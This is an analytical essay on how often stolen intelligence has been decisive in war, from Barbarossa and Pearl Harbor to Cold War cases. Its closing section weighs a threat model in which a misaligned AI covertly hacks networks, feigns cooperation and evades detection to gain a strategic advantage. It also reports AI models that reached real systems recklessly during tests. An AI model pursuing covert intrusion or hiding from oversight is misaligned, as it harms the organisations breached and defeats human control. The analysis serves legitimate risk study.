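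A war in Europe is the clearest case in which these spies might have shifted the strategic balance. The Soviets could have combined Walker's cipher keys with Hanssen's documents on American war plans, while Tolkachev's information could have helped American pilots against Soviet fighters. A political crisis could also have made the lost agents more important. In August 1991 the head of the KGB and other hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and a well-placed source in the KGB might have given Washington a precise warning. The coup collapsed within three days, but such a warning might have mattered a great deal if the plotters had been better organised and Gorbachev had believed it.

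## Ignored warnings before Barbarossa and Pearl Harbor

Accurate intelligence has no effect if leaders do not believe it or if it never reaches the commander in danger. Soviet spies had been warning of a German attack for six months when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in Operation Barbarossa on 22 June 1941. The Americans were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages when Japan attacked their fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

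### The warnings that reached Stalin

*What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. The table lists some of the main ones. The Bucharest report comes from *Stalin's Blindness* (Washington Examiner), Sorge's May message from *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups* (Military Review), and Eden's warning from an archive list, *June (before June 22)* (Presidential Library).

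| Date | Source | Warning | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1940 | Soviet military attaché in Berlin | Hitler has ordered preparations for a war beginning in March | The informant had not seen the order |
| 26 March 1941 | Soviet military mission in Bucharest | The Romanian general staff expects an attack in two or three months | Second-hand |
| 19 April | Winston Churchill | German tank divisions have begun moving towards southern Poland | Britain badly needed an ally |
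| 21 May | Richard Sorge in Tokyo | War may begin at the end of May | He added that the danger might have passed for the year |
| 2 June | Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief | Detailed positions of German troops | He thought Germany would probably make peace with Britain first |
| 13 June | Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary | German troops are massing on the border | Britain badly needed an ally |
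| 16–17 June | Agent in the German Air Ministry | Preparations are complete | Stalin took the agent for a disinformer |
| 20 June | Sorge | The German ambassador thinks war is inevitable | No date |
| 21 June | Gerhard Kegel, a spy in the German embassy in Moscow | The staff expect war that night | Only hours remained |

The December report was right about Hitler's intention but wrong about most of the details. The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov explains in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* (*Stalin's Missed Chance*) that Hitler had signed the invasion plan on 18 December. The plan required the army to be ready by 15 May, not in March as the report said, and to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain was over, whereas the informant expected Germany to beat Britain first. Meltyukhov also argues that Stalin was planning to attack Germany, which most historians reject, but his criticism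 of the report does not depend on that claim.

Churchill based his warning on Ultra codebreaking but attributed the information to a trusted agent to protect the source, so Stalin could not tell how good the evidence was. Churchill wrote the warning on 3 April, but Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, had just sent the Soviet government a longer warning of his own and did not deliver Churchill's until the 19th.

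Later Soviet accounts credited Sorge, who became famous for his reports on Japan, with naming 22 June as the date of the German invasion, but his message of 20 June gave no date. Meltyukhov thinks that Sorge also unknowingly passed on disinformation from the German embassy in Tokyo.

A warning could even be right by luck. ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents* records a 24 April report from the German naval attaché in Moscow that Cripps was predicting war on 22 June. Hitler did not set that date until 30 April.

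### The ultimatum that never came

Germany could not hide an army of three million men, so it spread false explanations for why the army was there. One was that Hitler would soon demand territory and supplies, and the troops were there to frighten Stalin into agreeing. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had his staff spread a rumour that Hitler would ask for a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that many British officials also expected an ultimatum, even after decrypted Enigma messages revealed German orders for war.

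The story that Germany was massing troops to force concessions was clever because every new division on the border was as consistent with blackmail as with invasion. It also led Stalin to expect time to negotiate after the demands arrived. On 21 June his ambassador in Berlin was still trying to see the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had left the city to avoid him.

Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler supposedly told Stalin that German troops had moved east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading England. Steury notes that some readers may doubt the letters are genuine. If they are, Hitler had given Stalin two explanations for the troop movements other than a planned attack on the Soviet Union.

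Stalin also believed, with some reason, that Britain was trying to draw him into war with Germany. *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Roberts, 2018) describes how, after Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Scotland in May 1941 to seek peace, the British kept him in isolation and spread rumours that he wanted an Anglo-German alliance against the Soviet Union. They hoped to make Stalin more afraid of Germany, but he became more suspicious of Britain and discounted its accurate warnings.

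### Officials who feared Stalin

On 17 June Stalin summoned Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, to discuss the report from the Air Ministry. In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a memoir written in 1970, Fitin (2015) recalls worrying beforehand about what might happen if Stalin disliked something. Stalin did not offer him a seat. He asked who the source was, and Fitin described him as a well-informed German who shared their beliefs. After a long pause Stalin said "Disinformation!" and dismissed Fitin.

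Fitin remembered that the report had named 22 June. The published text contains no date, only a warning that a blow could come at any time, so he may have added the date with hindsight. The agent, Harro Schulze-Boysen, was genuine, and another Berlin agent, Arvid Harnack of the Economics Ministry, had been warning of war since the previous autumn.

Officials had seen what could happen to people who brought bad news. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, insisted on telling Stalin the truth. Stalin removed him in July 1940, and he was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, dismissed warnings as British or German disinformation and, according to HistoryNet, did all he could to reinforce Stalin's views. In June 1941 Golikov estimated that Germany had about 120 divisions facing the Soviet Union and about as many facing Britain. There were actually about 200 divisions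 on the Soviet border, 154 of them German.

Reports often combined accurate facts with a reassuring conclusion. Anderson (2000), reviewing Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, cites Beria's report of 2 June, which described the German deployments in detail but suggested that war would probably follow only after a deal between Germany and Britain.

Roberts considers Stalin's mistake rational. Stalin assumed that Hitler would not risk a war on two fronts, and he thought the Red Army could hold the frontier even if he got the date of the attack wrong. Roberts also notes that Stalin kept receiving reports that contradicted him. Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, doubts that Stalin was rational. Stalin had executed so many of his best intelligence officers that in 1940 Moscow had no contact with its agents in London. Roberts is right that the assumption about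 two fronts was reasonable, but Stalin needed advisers who would tell him if it was wrong, and he had frightened or killed most of them.

### How far to trust the next warning

By 21 June at least fourteen predicted dates had passed without an attack. A leader in that position should give the next warning less weight, and can calculate how much less using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

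Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader sees a 10 per cent chance of an attack next week, and a spy then reports that one will come that week. If an attack is coming, the leader has a 90 per cent chance of receiving such a report. At first he thinks false reports come before only 10 per cent of quiet weeks. Ten quiet weeks then pass, and spies had predicted an attack for six of them. He now puts the rate of false reports at 60 per cent.

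Out of 1,000 such weeks, 100 would bring an attack and 900 would be quiet. The table shows how many reports the leader would receive.

| Rate of false reports | True reports | False reports | Chance of attack after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 | 90 | 50 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 90 | 540 | 14 per cent |

Stalin was right to be sceptical of yet another date, because a report that would once have raised his estimate from 10 to 50 per cent should by then have raised it only to 14 per cent (90 ÷ 630).

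But 14 per cent is still a serious risk. If being caught unready would do 100 units of harm and a week on alert would do 5, the alert is worthwhile at any risk above 5 per cent. Stalin feared that an alert might provoke Hitler. That added danger was a reason to avoid a general mobilisation, but he could have moved aircraft away from crowded airfields near the border without looking as if he were about to attack.

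Not all the earlier dates were false alarms. Hitler's plan called for the army to be ready by 15 May, but he postponed the invasion. An agent who named mid-May could have been reporting the plan correctly, so Stalin should not have counted every missed date against his spies.

Stalin also had new evidence of a different kind from the port of Riga, whose head reported on 20 June that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave the next day without finishing their loading or unloading. If such a departure had a 90 per cent chance of happening before an attack and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, it would raise the estimated chance of an attack from 14 to 75 per cent. If Stalin thought Hitler might also withdraw the ships as a bluff, and so put the chance of a departure without an attack at 30 per cent, the estimate would still rise to 33 per cent. Stalin let the ships go because he thought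 detaining them would give Hitler an excuse for war.

Golikov's agreement should have counted for nothing, because he would have called any warning disinformation, whether it was true or false. Stalin's worst error was to create a system in which officials repeated his own opinion to him and he mistook it for confirmation. Late on 21 June he finally allowed an order warning the border districts of a possible surprise attack on the 22nd or 23rd, but it came too late for most units to act on it.

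### What the Americans could read

Magic, the American name for intelligence from decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, made it clear by late November 1941 that war was close, but it did not show where Japan would attack. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), a history for the US National Security Agency, explains that the messages contained nothing about the movements of the Japanese fleet.

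That information was in naval messages, mostly in the code JN-25, which the Americans could barely read. From early September to 4 December they intercepted 26,581 messages in JN-25 and several lesser naval systems. Codebreakers translated the surviving messages in 1945 and 1946 and found references to carriers practising torpedo attacks on anchored warships, tankers fitted out for refuelling at sea, and three carriers taking extra fuel oil as deck cargo.

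Parker argues that the navy might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned its codebreakers to these messages. Two-thirds of its officer codebreakers were in Washington, where many were working on diplomatic traffic. He may be right, but the translated messages pointed to a distant naval target without naming Pearl Harbor. An analyst in 1941 would have had to pick them out from thousands of others without the benefit of hindsight.

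Traffic analysis could not make up for the missing intelligence. According to NSA, reports went to Washington by mail and ran two or three weeks behind, and Japanese operators sent dummy messages to mislead listeners. On 27 November, the day after Japan's main carriers left for Hawaii, the American station in the Philippines reported that they were still in home waters.

One diplomatic message did concern Pearl Harbor. On 24 September Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships were in each. The Americans intercepted the request in Hawaii but had to send it to Washington by mail, and the army did not translate it until 9 October. With hindsight the request looks like preparation for an air raid. Officers in Washington thought it might be a way to shorten the consul's reports, or help for saboteurs. Tokyo was also asking about ships at Manila,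 Panama and the American west coast. These explanations were reasonable, but exact positions inside a harbour are more useful to a bomber than to someone keeping track of a fleet.

Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, never saw the request, although he had asked for all important news at once. Inside Science reports that the offices of only ten people could read Magic, and the commanders in Hawaii were not among them. Washington sent them general warnings. The navy's messages of 24 and 27 November named the Philippines among the likely targets but not Hawaii. The army commander, General Walter Short, prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. He told Washington what he was doing, and nobody there corrected him.

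### The fourteen-part message

On 6 December Tokyo began sending its ambassador in Washington a long reply to the latest American proposals. By that evening the codebreakers had decrypted the first thirteen of its fourteen parts, and a naval officer took them to the White House. An aide who was present later testified that Roosevelt said, in substance, that this meant war.

The last part, which broke off the negotiations, arrived the next morning. It did not declare war or mention a target. In a separate message, Tokyo told the ambassador to deliver the reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, when it would be 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. Colonel Rufus Bratton of army intelligence thought such a precise time on a Sunday must mean an attack on an American base in the Pacific.

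Bratton tried to reach General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, at about nine, but Marshall was out riding and did not get to his office until after eleven. Marshall then wrote an alert to the Pacific commanders. He avoided the telephone because he thought the enemy might be listening, and army radio could not get through to Hawaii that morning, so the message centre used a commercial telegraph company. The telegram reached Honolulu at 7.33 local time, 22 minutes before the attack began. It was not marked urgent, and a motorcycle messenger delivered it to army headquarters at 11.45.

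If Marshall had telephoned Hawaii when Bratton first called, at about 3.30 a.m. Hawaiian time, the commanders there would have had more than four hours to man their guns and get fighters into the air.

### The claim that Roosevelt knew

In September 1944 the journalist John Flynn published a pamphlet accusing Roosevelt of provoking Japan into attacking so that the United States could enter the war. Others later claimed that Roosevelt knew the target and let the attack happen. Historians overwhelmingly reject this, mainly because no one has found a message or document in which anyone told him Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. The US Navy could hardly read the code used for the messages that might have suggested an attack there.

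The supposed motive is also weak. A Japanese attack that met a fully prepared fleet would have brought the United States into the war just as surely, so Roosevelt had no need to sacrifice the ships. He regarded Germany as the more dangerous enemy, and war with Japan did not guarantee war with Germany, which came only when Hitler declared it on 11 December. The plot would also have required the army and navy chiefs who received Magic to stay silent, but both sent warnings to the Pacific. The theory grew from the fact that Roosevelt did expect war, probably beginning in South-East Asia.

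### Explanations of surprise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) compared intelligence to listening for a signal through noise. The signals are the clues that point to the coming attack, and the noise is everything that points elsewhere. After the attack, the signals stand out because everyone knows what to look for. This explains very well why officers did not see the harbour grid as a warning, but less well why they missed the fleet. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, objected that the Americans had too few signals about Pearl Harbor, and the unread naval messages support his view.

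*Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Barton Whaley's study of the German invasion, concludes that German deception misled Stalin more than noise did. In Whaley's account, the Germans deliberately gave Stalin a clear and convincing false explanation, which left him confident in the wrong possibility rather than confused by too many. Better analysis can reduce noise, but when the enemy is practicing deception, an analyst who makes sense of all the evidence may only reconstruct the cover story. Whaley's account fits Stalin's belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum, though it gives less weight to the fear that kept his officials from challenging that belief.

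Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, that intelligence failures are inevitable. The most serious mistakes usually come from the leaders who use intelligence rather than the people who collect it, and each remedy creates its own problems. A government that goes on alert at every warning spends money, tires its troops and teaches them to ignore alarms. In June 1940 Marshall put Hawaii on alert against a possible raid, and nothing happened. Betts explains why reforms do not end surprise, but his argument is less useful for predicting which warnings will succeed.

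In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl compared intelligence failures with attacks that intelligence had helped to prevent or defeat. He found that general warnings were common but rarely enough. Success required a specific warning of the attack and a leader receptive to it. Midway is his best contrast with Pearl Harbor, because the intelligence officers Joseph Rochefort and Edwin Layton served in Hawaii both times. By June 1942 they had a specific warning, and their new commander, Chester Nimitz, trusted them.

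Both conditions had changed between the two battles, so comparing the battles cannot show which condition mattered more. Barbarossa helps separate them, since Stalin had fairly specific warnings and still did not act. One difficulty with Dahl's theory is the temptation to call a leader receptive simply because he acted. Historians can avoid this by looking at how he treated intelligence beforehand. Stalin, for example, dismissed Proskurov, his military intelligence chief, almost a year before the invasion.

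### What an earlier alert could have changed

If Stalin had believed his spies in early June, he could have saved many of the aircraft that the Germans destroyed on the ground. The army would probably still have suffered terrible losses because, as Roberts points out, it planned to meet an invasion with massive counter-offensives, which left its forward troops exposed to encirclement. The Soviet Union won the war despite the surprise, so an earlier alert would most likely have brought victory sooner and with fewer losses.

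At Pearl Harbor, a few hours' notice would have saved lives and aircraft, but the navy might have lost more ships. Nimitz later argued that if Kimmel had taken the fleet to sea, the faster Japanese carriers would have caught his old battleships in deep water. In the shallow harbour, the navy could raise most of the ships it lost, and six of the eight battleships there eventually returned to service. The American carriers were away that morning, and the United States would have outbuilt Japan with or without a warning.

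## How often stolen information has been decisive

Historians debating how much intelligence matters in war mostly argue over the same famous cases. Keegan used several of them in *Intelligence in War* to argue that "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge". David Kahn had already called intelligence "a secondary factor in war" in 1991. In his review of Keegan, Warner found this view reasonable and could think of no working historian of intelligence who disputed it.

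Historians disagree about how often the better-informed side won only because it was better informed.

### Battles won with good intelligence

Elder argues that intelligence can be decisive, and gives Midway and four other battles as examples. At Bull Run in July 1861, the first major battle of the American Civil War, about 36,000 Union troops advanced on 21,000 Confederates. Another 12,800 Confederates were further west, and their government would let them move only if an attack was imminent. On 16 July Rose Greenhow, who ran a fashionable salon in Washington, sent word that the Union army was marching that day. The western troops received their orders that night, and their arrival turned the battle on the 21st.

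In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli officers knew where every Egyptian aircraft was, when the pilots got up and when radar controllers changed shifts. Israel attacked 18 air bases in one morning and destroyed more than 300 of Egypt's 420 combat aircraft. Israel also had better-trained forces and better commanders, so even without such detailed knowledge it would probably have won, but in a longer and bloodier war.

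Elder concedes that intelligence alone won none of the five battles, but argues that the winners could not have used their forces so well without it. This is a good answer to Keegan about battles but a less convincing one about wars, because the Confederacy lost the Civil War and Germany, which won Elder's 1914 battle, lost the First World War. Elder's fifth case, the American landing at Inchon in Korea in 1950, routed the North Korean army, but China then intervened and the war ended in stalemate.

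The Hoover Institution reviewer thought Keegan's own cases could support the opposite conclusion. In the Shenandoah Valley, for example, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson held off a stronger army for as long as he knew the ground better. But local geography is hardly a secret, so the case is weak evidence about espionage. The reviewer also argued that intelligence matters more now that guided bombs hit their targets about 80 per cent of the time, since the main difficulty is knowing where to aim. That is true of tanks and airfields, but less so of guerrillas. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art and science of intelligence in war* gives an example from Afghanistan, where analysts saw photographs of men digging at night and concluded that they were burying bombs, when they were farmers working while it was cool.

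### Tannenberg, 1914

In August 1914 two Russian armies invaded East Prussia, on either side of the Masurian Lakes. Germany's one army there could fight either of them but not both together. The Russians sent many orders by radio without enciphering them. Jackson (2002), in *Tannenberg*, explains that commanders had not given every corps the full codes, for fear of losing them, and that many soldiers could not read. Military History Matters' *The battle of Tannenberg five misconceptions* adds that the Germans also sent uncoded messages because they were short of time.

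According to Elder, one message intercepted at Tannenberg in 1914 showed that the northern Russian army needed at least three days to reach the southern one, and another gave the southern army's positions and route. The Germans could therefore leave the north almost undefended and surround the southern army. They took about 95,000 prisoners. But German staff officers had rehearsed this situation in 1891, 1898 and 1899, and had learned to strike one Russian army before the other could help. Max Hoffmann, who helped to plan the battle, said afterwards that "we knew the enemy's plans", but also thought that any commander who followed the rehearsed plan would have had some success. The Germans were likely to win even without the intercepts, which probably made the victory overwhelming.

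### Warsaw, 1920

Poland's war with Soviet Russia is the strongest candidate for a decisive case. In August 1920 the Red Army reached Warsaw, and its victory might have ended Polish independence. Grajek's *Documents of Polish-Soviet War of 1919-1920 Codebreaking* calls codebreaking the cornerstone of the Polish victory. Jan Kowalewski, a lieutenant with no experience of ciphers, had broken the first Soviet cipher in a single night in 1919. As the Poles retreated in 1920, they wrecked the telegraph lines, which forced the Soviets to use radio.

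Soviet clerks replaced each letter with two digits from a grid, and often added a short key to disguise the result. One key was 234571, written forwards and then backwards. These twelve digits repeated throughout the message, so the same two digits were added to every sixth letter, and codebreakers could treat the message as six simple ciphers. In early August the mathematician Wacław Sierpiński broke a new key using one message, which contained the Soviet plan for taking Warsaw.

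The historian Jerzy Borzęcki is more cautious, calling radio intelligence important but "not absolutely crucial" in a 2017 article quoted in *Warschau 1920* (silesia, 2017), a post on a German history forum. Polish generals still expected the main attack from the wrong direction, and some decrypts came too late. Before the counter-attack that won the battle, the Polish commander, Józef Piłsudski, thought a report on one Soviet force was too good to be true. The Soviets intercepted the Polish order for a major counter-offensive and still lost. The historian Norman Davies credits the victory to the defenders, the volunteers and Piłsudski's counter-attack. Borzęcki's evidence weakens Grajek's claim but does not refute it, because even imperfect warning may have saved a city in such danger.

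### Washington, 1921–22

At the Washington Naval Conference, the United States proposed a 5-5-3 ratio for the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets. Japan wanted 3.5 instead of 3. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau learned that Tokyo would accept 3 if it had to. The Americans held out, and Japan gave way. The NSA credits Yardley with enabling the Americans to out-negotiate the Japanese.

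An essay in the agency's own *United States Cryptologic History* series is more sceptical. Britain and the United States both wanted 5-5-3 and had strong bargaining positions, and the *New York Times* guessed how much Japan would concede. Japan's Admiral Katō asked for only "slightly greater than 60 percent" in a press statement quoted in a US State Department telegram that November. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of battleships, so the difference between a Japanese share of 3 and 3.5 was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest ships permitted. Japan also scrapped far fewer ships than the other two powers, and the United States later failed to build up to its limits.

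The next two naval conferences are a useful check on how often stolen information is decisive, because they are not remembered as intelligence triumphs. At Geneva in 1927, British codebreakers read all the main American and Japanese systems, but the conference collapsed because the governments wanted incompatible things. At London in 1930, they apparently read every other delegation's messages. Britain still ended up weaker at sea, because its prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had already accepted many American demands in the hope of wider disarmament.

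### Crypto AG

From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. Many of those governments received machines with a weakness that American codebreakers knew how to exploit. *The Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed the arrangement in 2020, using an internal CIA history.

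The Americans read Iranian messages while Iran held American diplomats hostage from 1979 to 1981, and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War of 1982. Yet the hostages spent 444 days in captivity, and Britain still had to retake the islands by force. The Soviet Union and China did not buy the machines, so the operation gave the Americans no direct access to their most important rivals' messages. The Americans read a huge number of secrets, but it is much less clear which outcomes changed as a result.

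### Why nobody can calculate a frequency

Historians cannot work out how often espionage has been decisive, because there is no complete list of the operations states have tried and the cases they know about are a biased sample. Writers prefer dramatic stories, so they write more about spies who changed a battle than about the many agents who reported nothing useful. Intelligence services also have little reason to publicise their failures.

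Some successes stay secret for decades, as Ultra did. The father of Hew Strachan, who wrote the Engelsberg Ideas article, was an intelligence officer who took part in a British raid on Norway's Lofoten Islands in 1941. Until shortly before his death in 2000, he believed the raid's aim had been to destroy fish-oil factories, when it had actually been to capture Enigma material. The Polish codebreakers' archive passed through German and Soviet hands, then lay in the files of communist Poland's secret police until that government fell. An important success from the past few decades could easily still be secret.

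People who know about an operation may also misjudge it. Flicke wrote in *The Early Development of Communications Intelligence* that events at Tannenberg would have been "entirely different" without the intercepts, whereas the German official history insisted that the commanders had made their critical decisions independently of them. Flicke had worked in radio interception and the official historians were defending the generals, so both had reasons to slant their accounts. Flicke also credits intercepted German messages with saving France at the Marne in September 1914, because they revealed a gap between two German armies. Strachan credits French aircraft, which tracked the German advance. If the intercepts and the aircraft pointed to the same opportunity, neither may have been essential.

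Rivals' successes can also cancel out. Flicke thought the opposing interception services on the Western Front largely neutralised each other. Once, the Germans overheard the time of a French attack and telephoned a warning to their own troops. The French overheard the warning and attacked several hours early. A historian who knew only about the German interception would count the interception as a success.

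### The cases compared

The table grades each case by its effect on the whole contest between the states, so Midway counts as "accelerating" even though the codebreaking was decisive in the battle. "Accelerating" also covers information that delayed a defeat, as at Bull Run. The last column shows how well the evidence supports the grade.

| Case | Information taken | Use | What else it needed | Grade | Evidence |
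|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull Run, 1861 | Date of Union advance | Uniting two armies | Trains and troops | Accelerating | Moderate |
| Tannenberg, 1914 | Russian radio orders | Surrounding an army | Rehearsed plan, railways | Accelerating | Moderate |
| The Marne, 1914 | German radio messages | Finding a gap | Allied counter-attack | Unclear | Weak |
| Jutland, 1916 | German fleet orders | Sailing early; later decrypts mostly unused | Clear reports to Jellicoe | Marginal | Strong |
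| Zimmermann telegram, 1917 | German offer to Mexico | Publication | U-boat attacks | Marginal | Moderate |
| Warsaw, 1920 | Soviet plans and orders | Preparing the defence | Volunteers, counter-attack | Possibly decisive | Moderate |
| Washington Conference, 1921–22 | Japan's lowest acceptable ratio | Holding out for it | Strong bargaining position | Marginal | Moderate |
| Sorge, 1941 | Japanese intentions | Perhaps moving troops | Stalin's trust | Marginal | Moderate |
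| Barbarossa, 1941 | German preparations | Almost none | A leader who believed it | Marginal | Strong |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Japanese diplomatic messages | General warnings | Readable naval messages | Marginal | Strong |
| Midway, 1942 | Japanese plan | Ambush | Carriers and luck | Accelerating | Strong |
| Ultra, including the Atlantic | German and Italian messages | Steering convoys, planning battles | Ships, aircraft, armies | Accelerating | Strong |
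| Japanese shipping codes | Convoy routes | Directing submarines | Working torpedoes | Accelerating | Moderate |
| Soviet atomic bomb | American design | Copying it | Uranium and reactors | Accelerating | Strong |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Early American ideas | Research that failed | A workable design | Marginal | Strong |
| Soviet technology collection | Western weapons and electronics | Copying and improving | Capable factories | Accelerating | Moderate |
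| East German industrial spying | Western industrial secrets | Raising productivity | Skilled industry | Marginal | Strong |
| Cambridge Five, apart from atomic reports | British secrets | Protecting spies, negotiating | Moscow's trust | Marginal | Moderate |
| Penkovsky | Soviet missile manuals | Assessing missiles in Cuba | Aerial photographs | Accelerating | Moderate |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Egyptian air force routines | Bombing aircraft on the ground | Trained pilots | Accelerating | Moderate |
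| Walker ring | American cipher keys | Reading naval messages | A war | Marginal | Moderate |
| Tolkachev | Soviet radar designs | Designing countermeasures | American industry | Accelerating | Moderate |
| Ames and Hanssen | Names of American agents | Arrests | A stronger Soviet economy | Marginal | Strong |
| Crypto AG | Many governments' messages | Diplomacy and small wars | Customers who trusted the machines | Unclear | Weak |
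| Chinese theft of fighter data | American designs | Improving Chinese aircraft | Engines and skilled workers | Accelerating | Weak |
| American personnel and call records | Files on millions of people | Probably finding spies | Good analysis | Unclear | Weak |

Of the 26 cases, one is possibly decisive, 11 are accelerating, 11 are marginal and three are unclear. None is clearly decisive.

These numbers cannot give the odds for the next operation. Even if the 23 graded cases were a random sample, one success would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 22 per cent. The total also depends on how the cases are divided. Ultra is one row here, but a historian could split it into dozens of battles.

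The count does support a weaker conclusion, that stolen information has rarely been decisive. Writers look for decisive cases, so these should be overrepresented among the famous ones, yet they are rare even there. Successes that are still secret could change this picture for recent decades, but they are less likely to change it for the two world wars, because so many of the archives are now open.

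Stolen information is rarely decisive partly because most contests are too uneven for it to reverse. Suppose good intelligence is worth as much as having 10 per cent more troops. It changes the winner only if the better-informed side is the weaker one and has at least 91 per cent of its enemy's strength (1 ÷ 1.1). If the weaker side is equally likely to have anything from half to all of the stronger side's strength, and each side is equally likely to have the intelligence, this happens in about 9 per cent of wars. The real value of intelligence varies enormously, but the example shows why it could help in almost every war and still seldom decide one. Intelligence came closest to being decisive at Warsaw because the two sides were near enough in strength for a single battle to settle the war.

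## Whether secretly gathered information could give an AI a decisive advantage

Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Such an advantage is much harder to gain than a decisive piece of information. Decrypts were decisive at Midway because they changed who won one battle. The United States did not dominate the world even when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

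Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposed a lower threshold than a decisive advantage, called a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose "a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI might be able to cause a disaster with stolen secrets even if it could not rule anyone afterwards, so evidence that it could not dominate the world would not show that it was safe.

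### The argument and the old limits

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument that such an AI could win by gathering information has four premises:

1. It could collect secrets from a great many governments and companies.
2. It could understand them, including connections that none of their owners had noticed.
3. It could act on them without anyone noticing in time to stop it.
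4. It could in this way build a lead that no rival, or alliance of rivals, could reverse.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI's lead comes mostly from its own abilities, and stolen secrets play a smaller part. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, the AI first improves itself until it far surpasses humans at skills such as hacking, strategy and research. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and finally acts openly.

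The table compares the limits that held back human spies with what a very capable AI might change.

| Limit on past espionage | Example | Effect of a very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too few readers | Moscow never translated much of what Guy Burgess supplied | Removes most of the limit |
| Clues held in different places | Washington had Tokyo's request about Pearl Harbor, but Admiral Kimmel never saw it | Removes most of the limit for material the AI can reach |
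| Leaders who distrusted spies | Stalin dismissed the report from the German Air Ministry | Removes the limit only if the AI acts for itself |
| Engineers who could not use a design | East Germany struggled to make a copied memory chip | Helps more with design than with production |
| Scarce materials and factories | The Soviet bomb project was short of uranium | Changes little at first |
| Rivals who respond | Germany sent U-boats to the Mediterranean after losing supply ships | Changes little, because rivals have AI too |

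### Collecting and understanding secrets

AI systems have recently become much better at breaking into networks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them on simulated company networks, says a model completed the attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time in April 2026, in three of ten attempts. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network, whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. The models did this without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

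The test does not show that the model could spy on a well-guarded ministry for years. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. The security company Irregular tested the older of the two models on real software and hardware, and reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult category.

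Governments can also keep their most sensitive plans off computer networks. Hitler banned radio messages while preparing the Ardennes offensive, and Admiral Scheer's signal before Jutland referred to written instructions that Room 40 could not read. Such precautions slow a government down, but an AI that could read every connected computer would still miss what officials wrote on paper or said in a closed room.

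Understanding the material used to require an enormous staff. The 20 terabytes that intruders took from the Pentagon's network would have filled 6 billion pages if it had all been plain text, at 300 million pages per terabyte. An analyst who read 500 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 48,000 years to read them all. An AI could divide the work among thousands of copies of itself and compare what they found. The main drawbacks would be the computing power required and the mistakes. If the AI wrongly marked one page in a million as important, it would have 6,000 false leads to check.

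Some of the stolen information might also be deliberately false. The CIA let the KGB steal faulty designs in the 1980s, and a government that suspected an AI was reading its files could plant false ones. An AI acting for itself would not have to convince a distrustful leader like Stalin, but it would still have to judge whether the information was true, which for a stolen turbine design would mean building the turbine.

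### Acting without being noticed

Secrecy becomes harder to keep as an operation grows. Suppose an AI has to break into 300 networks, and each intrusion has a 1 per cent chance of discovery. If those chances are independent, the AI has about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300 intrusions undetected (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the chance of discovery is 0.1 per cent, that figure rises to 74 per cent. The test on the simulated network did not measure the chance of discovery per intrusion, because nobody was trying to catch the model.

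Discovering one intrusion might not expose the whole operation. Investigators could blame it on criminals or a foreign government, as they often do now, and never connect it to an AI acting alone.

Some evidence comes from real intrusions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting signs that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that they had coordinated with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued goals of their own.

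The incidents show that an AI can harm real organisations without its developer intending it. They do not show an AI patiently gathering secrets, since each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and the models kept to the exercises they had been given. But one intrusion in January went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found it in August, even though the model had made no attempt to hide it. A hidden intrusion might go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

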